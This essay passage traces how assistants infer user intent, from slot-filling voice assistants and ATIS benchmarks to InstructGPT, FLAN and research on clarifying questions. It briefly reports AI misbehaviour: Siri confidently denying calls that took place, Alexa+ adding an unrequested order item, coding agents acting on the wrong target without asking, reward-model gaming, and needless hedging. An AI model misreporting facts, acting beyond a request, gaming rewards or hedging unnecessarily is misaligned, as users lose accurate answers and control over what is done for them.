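When someone says "wake me at seven" to an assistant, a speech recogniser first turns the sound into text. Like the spelling correctors in search engines, it judges each candidate by how well it fits the evidence and how likely people are to say it. Likelihood rules out "wake me at heaven". It doesn't help much with "wake me at eleven", which is also an ordinary request, so the recogniser has to tell the two apart by sound.

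A classifier then estimates the probability of each intent given the text and picks the most probable one. It has learned from sample phrases that "wake me" usually goes with setting an alarm.

A tagger labels each word:

| Word | Tag |
|---|---|
| wake | O |
| me | O |
| at | O |
| seven | B-time |
| on | O |
| weekdays | B-repeat |

O marks a word outside any slot, and B marks the first word of a slot. If the user had said "half past seven", the tags would be B-time, I-time, I-time, where I marks a word that continues the same slot.

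The assistant converts "seven" to 07:00 and "weekdays" to Monday to Friday, and passes the result to code that a developer has written for this intent:

`SetAlarm(time = 07:00, repeat = Monday–Friday)`

The code creates the alarm and returns a sentence for the assistant to speak. If the user had left out the time, the assistant could have asked for it. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asks for a cab and the assistant replies, "Where do you want to go?"

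Any of these stages can fail, and the user experiences each failure differently.

| Stage | Error | What happens to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | "Seven" becomes "eleven" | The alarm rings four hours late |
| Intent classifier | Chooses a reminder instead of an alarm | A notification appears at seven and the user sleeps through it |
| Slot tagger | Misses "weekdays" | The alarm rings tomorrow and never again |
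| Conversion of slots | Takes "seven" as 7 p.m. | The alarm rings at dinner |
| Developer's code | Sets the alarm on the kitchen speaker | The bedroom stays silent |

If the assistant confirmed the request with "OK, seven o'clock", the user would notice only the speech recogniser's error. A fuller confirmation would reveal more of the errors but would be tedious to hear every night. A user who discovers the mistake the next morning can't easily tell which stage caused it, so they may try speaking more clearly even if the recogniser wasn't at fault.

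This design handles more varied wording than LUNAR but is less able to combine ideas. A classifier can often handle a phrasing that wasn't among its training examples. But an assistant with one intent for alarms and another for calendars can't carry out "wake me an hour before my first meeting" unless a developer has foreseen that request.

### Airline questions as a test

Researchers had worked out much of this method on a far narrower subject. In the early 1990s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored ATIS (Air Travel Information System), a collection of spoken questions about flights. In the first recordings, volunteers planned trips by talking to what seemed to be a computer, while people out of sight transcribed their words and helped produce the answers. Microsoft later studied Excel users in much the same way.

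Several research teams built systems that extracted an origin, a destination and a date from each question and used them to query an airline database. GUS, a program at Xerox PARC, had already filled in slots for air travel in 1977, but ATIS gave all the teams the same sentences to practise on. Later researchers labelled these sentences with intents and word-by-word tags, and ATIS became a standard test for predicting both. In "show me flights from Boston to Denver", the tagger has to use "from" and "to" to identify the origin and the destination, because a list of city names doesn't show which is which.

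Early systems usually had separate models for the tags and the intent, and an error in one could cause an error in the other. If someone says "play Seven", meaning the film, a separate tagger may label "Seven" as a time. A joint model is a single neural network that produces both the intent and the tags. It uses the same internal representation of the sentence for both, so signs that the user wants to play something also make it less likely to label "Seven" as a time. Kumar and colleagues tried both joint and separate models in Alexa.

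By the late 2010s, the best joint models chose the right intent for about 97% of the ATIS test sentences and scored about 96% on slots. These results are less impressive than they look. About seven in ten test sentences ask for flights, so a program that always chose that intent would be right most of the time. The usual test set also has fewer than 900 sentences, so a lead of one percentage point is a difference of about nine sentences.

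The scores also measure each part of a request separately, but a user needs every part to be right. If an assistant has a 97% chance of choosing the right intent and a 96% chance of filling each slot correctly, and the errors are independent, it will get all of a three-slot request right only 86% of the time (0.97 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96).

The larger limitation is that every request in ATIS was about air travel, so the models never had to recognise requests outside that subject, such as setting an alarm or ordering a pizza.

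### Requests that fit nothing on the list

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) tested that ability with 22,500 requests covering 150 intents in ten areas, including banking, travel and cooking, and 1,200 more that fitted none of the intents. Crowd workers wrote all of them in the style they would use with an assistant. Each intent had 100 requests for training, about what a small team could afford to collect, and 30 for testing.

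The requests outside the list were hard to collect. Some were workers' failed attempts to write a request for one of the intents. Others came from prompts on topics the researchers had found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, but only about 69% of the requests written from these prompts turned out to be outside the list. As a result, the requests outside the list are realistic near misses. For example, "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" matches an intent, but "create a contact labeled mom" does not.

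The researchers trained each classifier on some out-of-scope requests, treating "none of these" as a 151st intent. Companies built assistants on platforms such as Rasa and Google's Dialogflow. BERT is a language model that Google had added to its search engine.

| Classifier | Known intents chosen correctly | Out-of-scope requests detected, after 100 examples | After 250 examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
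| BERT | 96.9% | 40.3% | 59.2% |
| Rasa | 91.5% | 45.3% | 66.0% |
| Dialogflow | 91.7% | 14.0% | 28.5% |

BERT was the best at recognising known intents, but after training on 100 examples of out-of-scope requests, it still assigned almost 60% of such requests to an intent that did not fit. When the researchers rejected any request for which the classifier's top probability was too low, BERT detected 52.3% of the out-of-scope requests. In another trial, they added thousands of Wikipedia sentences as further examples of what to reject, and BERT detected only about 40%, perhaps because encyclopedia sentences don't resemble requests to an assistant.

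Rejecting requests whose highest probability falls below a threshold can't solve the problem by itself, because the classifier's probabilities only compare the intents on its list with one another. If "create a contact labeled mom" resembles requests to send a text much more than it resembles the other 149 intents, the classifier can wrongly label it as a request to send a text and give that label a high probability.

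These failures could easily outnumber the ordinary ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are outside the list. At the rates BERT achieved with the threshold (96.2% on known intents), the assistant would get about 34 of the 900 known requests wrong and fail to detect about 48 of the other 100. The real proportion of requests outside the list will depend on the assistant and how well its users know it.

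Larson and colleagues cared more about assistants accepting unsupported requests than about their rejecting supported ones. After a wrong rejection, the user hears that the assistant can't help and may try other words, but an assistant that wrongly accepts a request may do something the user never asked for.

### What people learned to ask

For *Like Having a Really Bad PA* (2016), Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 regular users of voice assistants between November 2014 and February 2015. Ten used Siri, five used Google Now, the forerunner of Google Assistant, and one used Microsoft's Cortana; two of them used both Siri and Google Now. Nearly all iPhone owners had tried Siri by around this time, but most used it rarely, so the interviewees were more committed than most users.

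Most participants began by playing with the assistant, asking for jokes or looking for other humorous replies its designers had hidden. This drew people in, but it also misled them about what else the assistant could do. One participant was surprised that Siri "nailed the jokes" and then failed to handle her ordinary requests. The designers had written the jokes by hand for particular phrases, so the jokes didn't show that the assistant could understand requests in general.

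When participants turned to practical tasks, they started with natural questions such as whether to take an umbrella. If a question didn't work, they dropped words until it did. All 14 described learning to speak this way, with fewer words, simpler terms or more careful pronunciation. One man asked for "directions from St Pancras to Waterloo station" in the street and saved fuller sentences for when he was alone. Another had concluded that "weather" was the only word that mattered.

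Users also learned not to ask follow-up questions. When someone asked about today's weather and then added "what about tomorrow", Siri offered to search the web for those words.

Users usually gave up on a task after two to six failures. One man never managed to book cinema tickets through Siri and stopped trying. Most participants ended up with a few dependable uses, mainly checking the weather and setting reminders, often when their hands were busy. They avoided tasks where a mistake would be embarrassing. Several would not let the assistant make phone calls in case it rang the wrong person, and even the two most dedicated users checked messages on the screen before sending them.

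Half of the participants said they did not know what their assistant could do. One complained that the possibilities were so broad that "I just feel lost". Database users had faced the same uncertainty, but they at least knew what subject the database covered. A failed request for cinema tickets could mean that Siri had misheard, that the wording was wrong, or that Siri could not handle such requests at all, and people without technical knowledge often blamed themselves. Those who understood the technology expected less of it and tried more ways of asking.

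The two dedicated users got further by studying the system. One told Siri who his parents were, checked that their addresses were in his phone, and then asked for a reminder to call his mother when he reached his father's house. It worked, but he had to make all these preparations for what he called "something very basic".

The study is better evidence of how people come to use so little of an assistant than of how common these experiences were. After each failure, participants learned to avoid that type of request, and they had no easy way to find out if it later began to work. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common this was. Nine of the participants were men and twelve were British, and the products have changed since. Four of the five women said that their assistant did not reliably recognise their voice, which would be serious if it held more widely, but the sample is much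 too small to show that.

### Twenty-five thousand skills

Engineering teams at Amazon wanted voice features much faster than the company's language experts could add them, so Amazon built a toolkit, first for its own developers and then for everyone else. The toolkit let developers create "skills" without knowing anything about speech recognition.

In one of Amazon's examples, a skill for horoscopes, the developer defines an intent called `GetHoroscope` with slots for the star sign and the date, supplies phrases such as "what is the horoscope for {Sign}", and writes the code that finds the horoscope. Amazon provided ready-made slot types for common kinds of information such as dates, so developers did not have to list the ways of saying "next Tuesday" themselves.

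Alexa was guaranteed to match a developer's sample phrases if the speech recogniser got the words right. For other wordings it used a statistical model, which had little training data because each developer could supply only a few samples. Amazon also wanted the models to train in minutes so that developers could test changes quickly, and accepted some loss of accuracy to achieve this.

By November 2017 developers had released more than 25,000 skills, and Amazon later put the total at over 100,000. Amazon kept skills separate so that one developer's phrases would not capture requests meant for another. A user normally had to enable a skill and then mention it by name, as in "What is trending on Twitter?", so adding a skill did not extend Alexa's abilities in the way that learning a new task extends a human assistant's. While a skill was open, Alexa's ordinary functions were unavailable. Kumar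 and colleagues acknowledged that this separation made skills harder to reach and conversations less natural.

Each new ability needed an intent, sample phrases and code, as well as users who remembered that it existed. Unlike a phone, a speaker has no icons to remind people of a skill they enabled last year. Amazon later had Alexa suggest a skill when it could not handle a request itself, but this helped only if the user thought to ask.

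As a result, according to Mint's *Smart speakers are stuck in limbo*, people spent a decade using smart speakers for reminders, timers, weather updates and the occasional playlist. The interviews suggest that many would have used more features if they had known what would work, though some of this limited use may just reflect what people want from a speaker in the kitchen.

### Alexa+, Gemini for Home and the new Siri

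In 2025 Amazon and Google introduced assistants rebuilt around large language models, as The Verge's *The problems with AI in the smart home* reported. Amazon opened early access to Alexa+ in March 2025 and released it across the United States in February 2026. Google's replacement assistant for smart speakers is Gemini for Home. In June 2026 Apple presented a new Siri that uses Google's Gemini models, ahead of its release with iOS 27. Reviewers tested trial versions that summer.

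Developers still have to write the code that turns on a lamp. Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* reports that Amazon connects Alexa+ to "experts", groups of programs and instructions for particular kinds of task. But a language model can identify which experts a request needs, so developers don't have to anticipate every way a user might phrase it.

Users benefit most when they speak indirectly or refer back to something. BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026* notes that people can say "the living room is too dark" to get more light, ask for several actions in one sentence, or correct a reminder by saying "change that to" and a new time. The reviewer in Mint's *Amazon Alexa+ review* no longer had to remember device names.

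Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better?* describes a test similar to the alarm example. The reviewer asked the new Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm and then asked what other alarms were set around that time. Siri listed 7:33 and 7:36, and turned them on when the reviewer asked for "those" too. The old Siri would have needed the reviewer to repeat the times.

However, simple commands sometimes worked less well than before. A mobiFlip reviewer who had used Alexa for years to switch lights, set timers and play the radio turned Alexa+ off after a week, complaining that Amazon had spoiled the things that used to work well (*Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet*, 2026). BGR mentions users who complained of delays, or whose Alexa+ turned on the bedroom lights instead of the living room's or set reminders for the wrong time. BGR's *Why There's Simply No Need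 For Amazon Alexa Anymore* reports that early users of Gemini also complained about its reliability.

VirasoroVirtual's *Alexa Plus* (2026) summarises a year-long test of Alexa+. Responses to general questions and timer requests took 10 to 15 seconds in 2025 and later took 3 to 5. Alexa+ also became better at controlling the home, but only after the tester had spent months deleting old routines and duplicate devices. It still could not reliably make coffee with a compatible machine, and it added an item she hadn't asked for to a food order.

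These are individual experiences and complaints, so they don't tell us how often the new assistants fail compared with the old ones. *Amazon’s big plan to beat ChatGPT* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports Amazon's own figure that people have twice as many conversations with Alexa+ as with its predecessor. This suggests that many people like the new version, but the figure might also include repeated attempts at the same request.

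The old design offers a likely explanation for the lost reliability. Once the recogniser had produced a phrase from the developer's list, fixed rules mapped it to the same intent every time. A language model works out the action afresh for each request and may not always choose the same one. A journalist who interviewed two professors about the problem concluded, in an article carried by Digitpatrox, that companies could make the new assistants do almost everything the old ones did, but that this would take a lot of work and companies have more exciting and profitable things to work on than switching on lights reliably.

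The new assistants also refuse less often. A reviewer in T3's *I've been using Alexa+ for two weeks* was pleased to get detailed replies to questions that used to produce "Hmm, I'm not quite sure how to answer that." The old response was annoying, but users learned from it that they had reached a limit. The Techlicious reviewer asked the new Siri when a certain contact had last called. It replied that there was no record of any call, although that person had called several times in recent weeks. Someone who didn't remember those calls would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

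## Instruction-tuned language models: why broad intent inference became feasible

Alexa's developers listed the requests it could handle, and LUNAR's developers wrote rules for the sentences it could parse. Three differences let large language models attempt requests that nobody prepared for. Pretraining gives them general knowledge and familiarity with the many ways people phrase things. They use the whole conversation as evidence of what the user wants. And their developers have trained them to act on requests, whereas a model with only pretraining would often just continue the text.

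### What a model learns from predicting text

During pretraining, a language model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the word that actually followed a little more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started with a Google model pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, computer code, dialogue and Wikipedia.

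Much of this text records what people want and why. It includes advice on freeing disk space, complaints from people who deleted the wrong thing, and probably accounts of accidents like Gravier's. A model predicts such text better if it has learned that people empty `/tmp` to get rid of clutter and get upset when they lose `/usr`. Cyc's staff had to enter such facts by hand.

The model also encounters the same request in thousands of wordings, many of them misspelled or ungrammatical. One person writes "free up some room", another writes "disk full, help", and both get similar replies. A programmer writing rules for these requests would have to anticipate each wording, or at least each type of wording.

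Knowledge acquired this way is much harder to check than a rule. A doctor could type `WHY` to see the rule MYCIN was applying, but a language model's knowledge is spread over billions of parameters. Some of it is also wrong. When researchers asked GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it generated the answer that the pumpkin would pull the ball in because pumpkins are strong magnets.

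### The whole conversation as evidence

A language model predicts each word from all the text before it, up to some maximum length, so its designers don't need to build a separate system for follow-up questions. When someone asked about today's weather and then added "what about tomorrow", early Siri couldn't interpret the follow-up. A language model's input includes the first question, which makes the second easy to interpret.

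The model can fill in other missing details in the same way. Suppose an office worker mentions that the firm keeps backups for ninety days, later complains that the disk is full, and then types "delete the old backups". Nobody has defined a slot for the age of a backup, but the first remark suggests that "old" means more than ninety days, and the second suggests that the purpose is to free space. Interlisp's tools could fall back on the last thing the user had worked on, while a language model can use any earlier remark, although it may pick the wrong one.

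Users can also show the model what to do by giving examples, as they can with Flash Fill. Someone might enter several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then a review without a label. The model can infer that it should supply the missing label. Unlike Flash Fill, it does not produce a small program that the user could run on other data.

But a model that uses the whole conversation also uses its own earlier guesses. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that a model can silently assume a value for something it never asked about, and that an early assumption affects every later turn. If the office worker had not mentioned the ninety days and the model had assumed thirty, that figure might have shaped all its later advice, and the worker might not have found out until the backups were gone.

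### Why a base model answers a request with more requests

Pretraining alone does not produce an assistant, because the most likely continuation of a request is often something other than an answer. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, and compared its responses with GPT-3's. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 replied with more requests, first "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and then others about relativity, the big bang and evolution.

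This prediction is reasonable because a line like that could easily come from a list of exercises for teachers. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 predicted the pattern as if the text came from a random webpage.

InstructGPT's answer was that people "went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and sent the pictures back for everyone to see. The request did not specify which landing to explain, which facts to include or how much the child already knew. The answer gave a few facts that a six-year-old could follow and left out dates, names and rockets. It was only one sentence long, although the user had asked for a few.

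Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give further comparisons:

| Request | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Write a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece | Three more story ideas in French | The beginning of the story, in French |
| Say what a particular list in a piece of code is for | Four multiple-choice options | An explanation that is not quite correct |
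| Say why it is important to eat socks after meditating | A mock dialogue about enlightenment | Several invented theories about why people do it |

The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate particular behaviour but did not pick the best or worst outputs. Both models failed on the question about socks. InstructGPT treated the question as a request for an explanation but did not reject its false premise.

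Before InstructGPT, GPT-3's users learned to write requests as unfinished documents in which the answer would come next, much as Siri's users had learned to drop words. To get names for a baby boy, a user could write a heading, list "Alfred" and "Theo" as the first two items, and stop after the number 3.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages.

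In the first stage, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Contractors also wrote most of the prompts, because customers had rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. Later prompts came mainly from customers trying an early version of InstructGPT.

For the second stage, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives an answer a score. The difference between two scores represents how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other:

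P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point more than B, and to 88% if A scores two points more. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the third stage, InstructGPT answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored its answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, so a model trained only to raise its scores might learn to write odd text that happened to score well. To limit this, the researchers penalised answers that the first-stage model would have been unlikely to give.

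OpenAI's researchers asked the contractors to do their best to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and to skip prompts that were too unclear. The instructions for the final evaluation listed examples of helpful behaviour, including "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". This is close to Teitelman's ideal, but he had to write a procedure for inferring intent, whereas OpenAI could rely on the contractors' judgment and train the model on the results.

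The instructions also set limits on guessing. A good answer would ask for clarification if the request was too confusing, and it would not invent context. For instance, a polite reply to an email should not make up a claim that the user is busy now but free next weekend. A model asked to write to Socrates, however, could invent any details the letter required.

The raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, the raters preferred its answers 85% of the time. Customers had written the test prompts for an earlier version of InstructGPT, so the prompts might have favored it. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with prompts written for GPT-3 and got similar results.

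InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. It sometimes accepted false premises or failed to follow requests with several conditions, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also hedged on questions with fairly clear answers. Asked what happens when a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin, it wrote that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the size of the cannonball. On tasks that called for answers based only on the user's text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also usually obeyed harmful instructions, which the researchers considered perhaps its greatest limitation.

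### Tasks the model had not practised

A company can't write examples of every request its users will make, so a model has to apply what it learned from some tasks to others. In 2021, Wei and colleagues tested this ability with a model called FLAN. They took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and answering questions, and for each one wrote ten templates that described the task in ordinary language. They sorted the datasets into 12 groups by type of task, left one group out of training, and tested the model on it.

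Before one test, for example, FLAN was trained on translation, sentiment analysis and other tasks, but not on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It was then instructed to do that. When neither model was given worked examples, FLAN did better than GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. This figure depends on using the instruction wording that had worked best for FLAN in preliminary tests.

The instructions themselves mattered. Wei and colleagues trained one model on the same datasets with just the inputs and correct outputs, such as an English sentence and its French translation, and another with only the name of the task and dataset added. Both did substantially worse on new tasks than the model trained with instructions such as "Please translate this sentence to French". So FLAN had learned something about following descriptions of tasks, and its improvement did not come only from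 training on many different tasks.

The effect of FLAN's training also depended on model size: it helped models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on new types of task, but made models with 8 billion or fewer worse at them. OpenAI succeeded with a model of only 1.3 billion parameters, but under a different test. Its test prompts came from new customers but were much like the training prompts, whereas FLAN was tested on types of task it had never practised. A small model may learn to answer familiar requests the way people want without being able to do much that is new.

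### Inferring a request and acting on it

GPT-3 may have been able to explain the moon landing even though it responded with a list of further requests. A model must be able to infer what someone wants and also be disposed to act on it, and a single bad answer may not be enough to tell which is missing.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-3 already had much of the ability. When researchers gave it the question about code repeatedly, it answered properly about half the time. It also did better when the prompt began with an introduction meant to put it in what they called an "instruction-following" mode. Two of the researchers competed for an hour each to find the best introduction. With the winning one, GPT-3's answers beat InstructGPT's 29% of the time, up from 15% without it.

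*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested a narrower ability: whether models could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. The largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the largest InstructGPT model 35.6%. No smaller version of either model reached 10%. So success on this task depended on model size, and instruction tuning did not help.

The small amount of computing used for tuning also suggests that the model's abilities came mostly from pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that tuning the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI suggested that so little extra training mainly "unlocks" abilities the model already has. The tuning probably also taught the model some new things, but it could hardly have supplied the general knowledge needed to answer a request about the moon landing.

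The raters' preference for the 1.3-billion-parameter model is mostly evidence of its disposition to follow the prompt, since it had far less capacity for knowledge than GPT-3. FLAN's weakest results support this reading. On tasks that involved finishing an incomplete sentence or paragraph, tuning improved the model on only three of seven datasets. A pretrained model is already disposed to continue text, so an instruction to do so adds little.

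This distinction between ability and disposition also explains why broad intent inference seemed to the public to appear suddenly. The ability had been growing with the size of pretrained models, but users could use it only by writing clever prompts. After OpenAI trained its models to follow instructions, people could ask for what they wanted directly.

### How often models supply what a prompt leaves out

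InstructGPT's test showed which answers raters liked, but not how often a model met an unstated need. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured this for developers who use one prompt to serve many customers. In one example, a developer prompts a model to give travel advice but doesn't mention visas. If the model doesn't remind customers about them, someone may be turned away at the border.

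The researchers assembled 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They took some from real prompts and got others by asking a language model what could go wrong. Human annotators then removed any requirement that none of them considered important. The researchers wrote prompts that stated only half of a task's requirements and checked whether the answers met all of them.

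An omitted requirement counted as guessed if at least 98% of the answers met it. On average, the models guessed 41.1% of omitted requirements. They guessed 70.7% of those about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional requirements, which apply only in some cases, such as warning about the weather. The models were therefore much better at supplying conventions that suit almost any user than at foreseeing special cases, such as a customer who might be stranded.

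More capable models did somewhat better. Llama 3.3 guessed about 37%, and o3-mini, which reasons before answering, guessed 44.7%. These models are now old, and current ones may well do better.

The guesses also changed between model versions. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and found that an update was almost twice as likely to reduce how often the models met a requirement by more than 20% if the prompt had left that requirement unstated. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to make its answers easy to skim without being told to. A developer who had relied on this habit would have had no reason to suspect the prompt, which had not changed. Companies may also change such habits on purpose, as some did when they later made their models more literal.

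Stating every requirement in the prompt doesn't reliably solve the problem. GPT-4o could follow almost any of the requirements when given it alone, but met an average of only 85% when a prompt contained 19 of them. The researchers got better results, with prompts over 40% shorter, by using a program that searched for the requirements worth stating and left out those the model would meet anyway. A developer would need to repeat the search for each new model, because it might meet different requirements without being told.

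The study covers only a few tasks, and its requirements reflect what the annotators thought mattered. A particular developer might not care about some of them, so a model that didn't guess those may not have made a mistake.

### Newer models and the habit of carrying on

A model that can't infer a missing detail can ask for it. Tests from 2026 suggest that models are still not very inclined to do so. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, which are language models that search for documents and write long reports with citations. They tested two specialised agents and GPT-5.4 with search tools.

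To learn what people leave out of their questions, they collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one of the agents. They compared the first and last versions of 203 questions that the junior researchers had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 cases, the last version contained information missing from the first. This was most often a limit on the subject, such as a period or place, but was sometimes a technical term or a preference about the answer.

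The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests. In one medical question, they replaced "non-aspirin NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". The agents' reports met the needs behind the original questions significantly less well, but their citations were about as accurate as before. Checking the references would therefore not reveal that a report was about the wrong drugs.

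The agents' behaviour is a better reason for concern than their lower scores. Nobody could reliably recover "non-aspirin" from "pain relievers", so the scores alone don't show that the agents did badly. But the agents often failed to recognise that something was missing, and even when they did, they often went ahead without asking. Their searches drew less on the user's question and more on what they had learned in training.

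Missing information can be hard to detect. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* contrasts it with ambiguity, which a careful reader can see in the wording. In a request about "old backups and logs", for example, the reader can see that "old" may or may not apply to the logs, but nothing in the request indicates that another department still needs one of the backups.

Unstated restrictions can matter more than unstated goals when an agent can act. *AM-Bench* (2026) therefore tests the two separately, by leaving out either the desired result or limits on what the agent may change and whose approval it needs. It still scores agents against the limits they were not told about. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents managing software often acted on the wrong target when instructions were unclear about it. Signs that a mistake would do widespread damage only weakly affected their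 behaviour, though by Horvitz's formula such signs should have made the agents much more reluctant to act.

Developers can train an agent to ask clarifying questions more often. In one test, an agent trained with a method called *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6% of the vague instructions. An agent that asked about everything would score 100% on that measure but be exhausting to use, so the researchers also measured how often the agent was right about whether it needed to ask. CLEAT scored 83.95%, the best of the methods they compared. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed considerably on this second measure, so an agent needs more than a general willingness to ask if it is to know when to do so.

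An agent may be able to supply some missing details without asking the user. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites work by Sarkar and colleagues in which a system rewrote users' instructions to fill in what they had left out, and the model's responses improved. If users can see the rewritten instruction, they can also confirm that it matches what they meant.

### Whether text alone can teach meaning

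Some researchers doubt that a model trained on text infers anything about what people mean. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate by it. In their view, understanding an expression means recovering that intention. They argue that a system trained only to predict form cannot learn to do this, however much text it has, because nothing in its training connects the words to anything outside language.

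They illustrate the argument with two people, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies to A. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

The octopus can manage small talk. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. The reply makes sense to A only because she assumes a person wrote it. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never connected the word "stick" with a stick, so it can't help. GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar question.

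Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, notes that Bender and Koller's argument implies that sufficiently complicated questions will expose the octopus. This prediction has not aged well, since current models can give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks and handle much harder practical questions.

A language model's good answers don't settle the philosophical dispute over whether it understands, which is partly about the word "understand". *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes that Bender and Koller's definition rules out understanding in any system that deals only with form. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) separates two senses of the word. If understanding means knowing how words and ideas are related, a system can obviously learn it from text, but if it means being able to act in the world,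 the system obviously needs other skills too.

A more recent reply is that text reflects the world more closely than the octopus story suggests. Language models and computer vision models both represent things as lists of numbers. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a simple linear transformation can closely align the two sets of lists, even when one model has learned only from text and the other only from images. If so, the arrangement of words in text must preserve a lot about how things resemble one another. This doesn't fully answer Bender and Koller, because finding the transformation normally requires some words already matched with pictures. But it suggests that the octopus might need to see only a few labelled objects to work out many of the rest.

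The argument may not apply to instruction-tuned models. Bender and Koller exempted systems that learn from more than form. They said one useful addition would be conversations marked to show whether each exchange had succeeded. OpenAI's rankings are similar, since they record people's judgments of whether an answer did what somebody wanted. Many newer models also learn from images and the results of running code.

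For DWIM, the octopus story is most useful as a reminder that no amount of training can supply the details of a user's particular situation. The octopus didn't know which sticks A had. Likewise, a language model may know everything about backups and still not know which of the office's two servers the worker means unless it looks or asks.

### Raters are not the people who asked

Another objection is that preference training teaches a model what raters approve of, which may differ from what users mean. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this. Their raters were contractors who had not written the customers' prompts, so they could only guess from the text what each customer wanted, and they did not know where the customer would use the answer.

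InstructGPT's hedging may be an example. The researchers had told raters to reward humility about uncertain answers, and suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general. Someone who asks what happens when a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin wants to hear that the pumpkin will be smashed to pieces. The raters' instructions also advised that "football" shouldn't mean American football. That suits most of the world, but it is the wrong reading for a user in Dallas who hasn't said where they live.

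To test whether InstructGPT had merely learned its own raters' tastes, the researchers hired other contractors who had produced none of the training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters, so the preference wasn't peculiar to the original group. But both groups came from the same agencies and had to guess the customers' intentions from the same text, so they could have made the same mistakes.

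The raters also disagreed with one another. Any two of them chose the same answer about 73% of the time, and OpenAI asked only one person about most comparisons. Where people wanted different things, the reward model learned something like a typical preference. A search engine that corrects `mistrale` to "mistral" has the same problem, because the correction helps most people but is wrong for the few who meant `mistrale`.

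The objection is weaker for ordinary requests. Almost everyone who asks for an explanation of the moon landing wants one, and a rater can see that GPT-3's list of further requests doesn't provide it. Raters become less reliable the more the right answer depends on facts about the user that aren't in the prompt.

Users could provide better evidence. Wen and colleagues collected rewordings from the people who had asked the questions, so the rewordings show what those users found missing from the first attempt. But they may not show what the users originally meant. Someone who adds "since 2020" after reading a report may have meant it all along, or may have realised only from the report that the older studies were no use to them.

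## Programming in natural language: from Dijkstra's objection to coding agents

Someone who asks a language model to explain the moon landing can read the answer and judge it. A program is harder to judge, because it also has to give the right results on data nobody has seen yet. Programmers have traditionally dealt with this by writing in formal languages, whose rules define what each valid expression does. Since the 1960s, some computer scientists have hoped people could give the same instructions in ordinary English. People can now try this with coding agents, language models that write, run and change programs.

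### The hope for English

COBOL, which a committee designed for business programs in 1960, already looked a little like English. A programmer could write `MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY` instead of `PAY = HOURS * RATE`. According to the *COBOL* entry in HOPL, an online encyclopedia of programming languages, the designers mostly replaced arithmetic symbols with words, since other languages already used words for nearly everything else. They wanted programs to be largely self-documenting.

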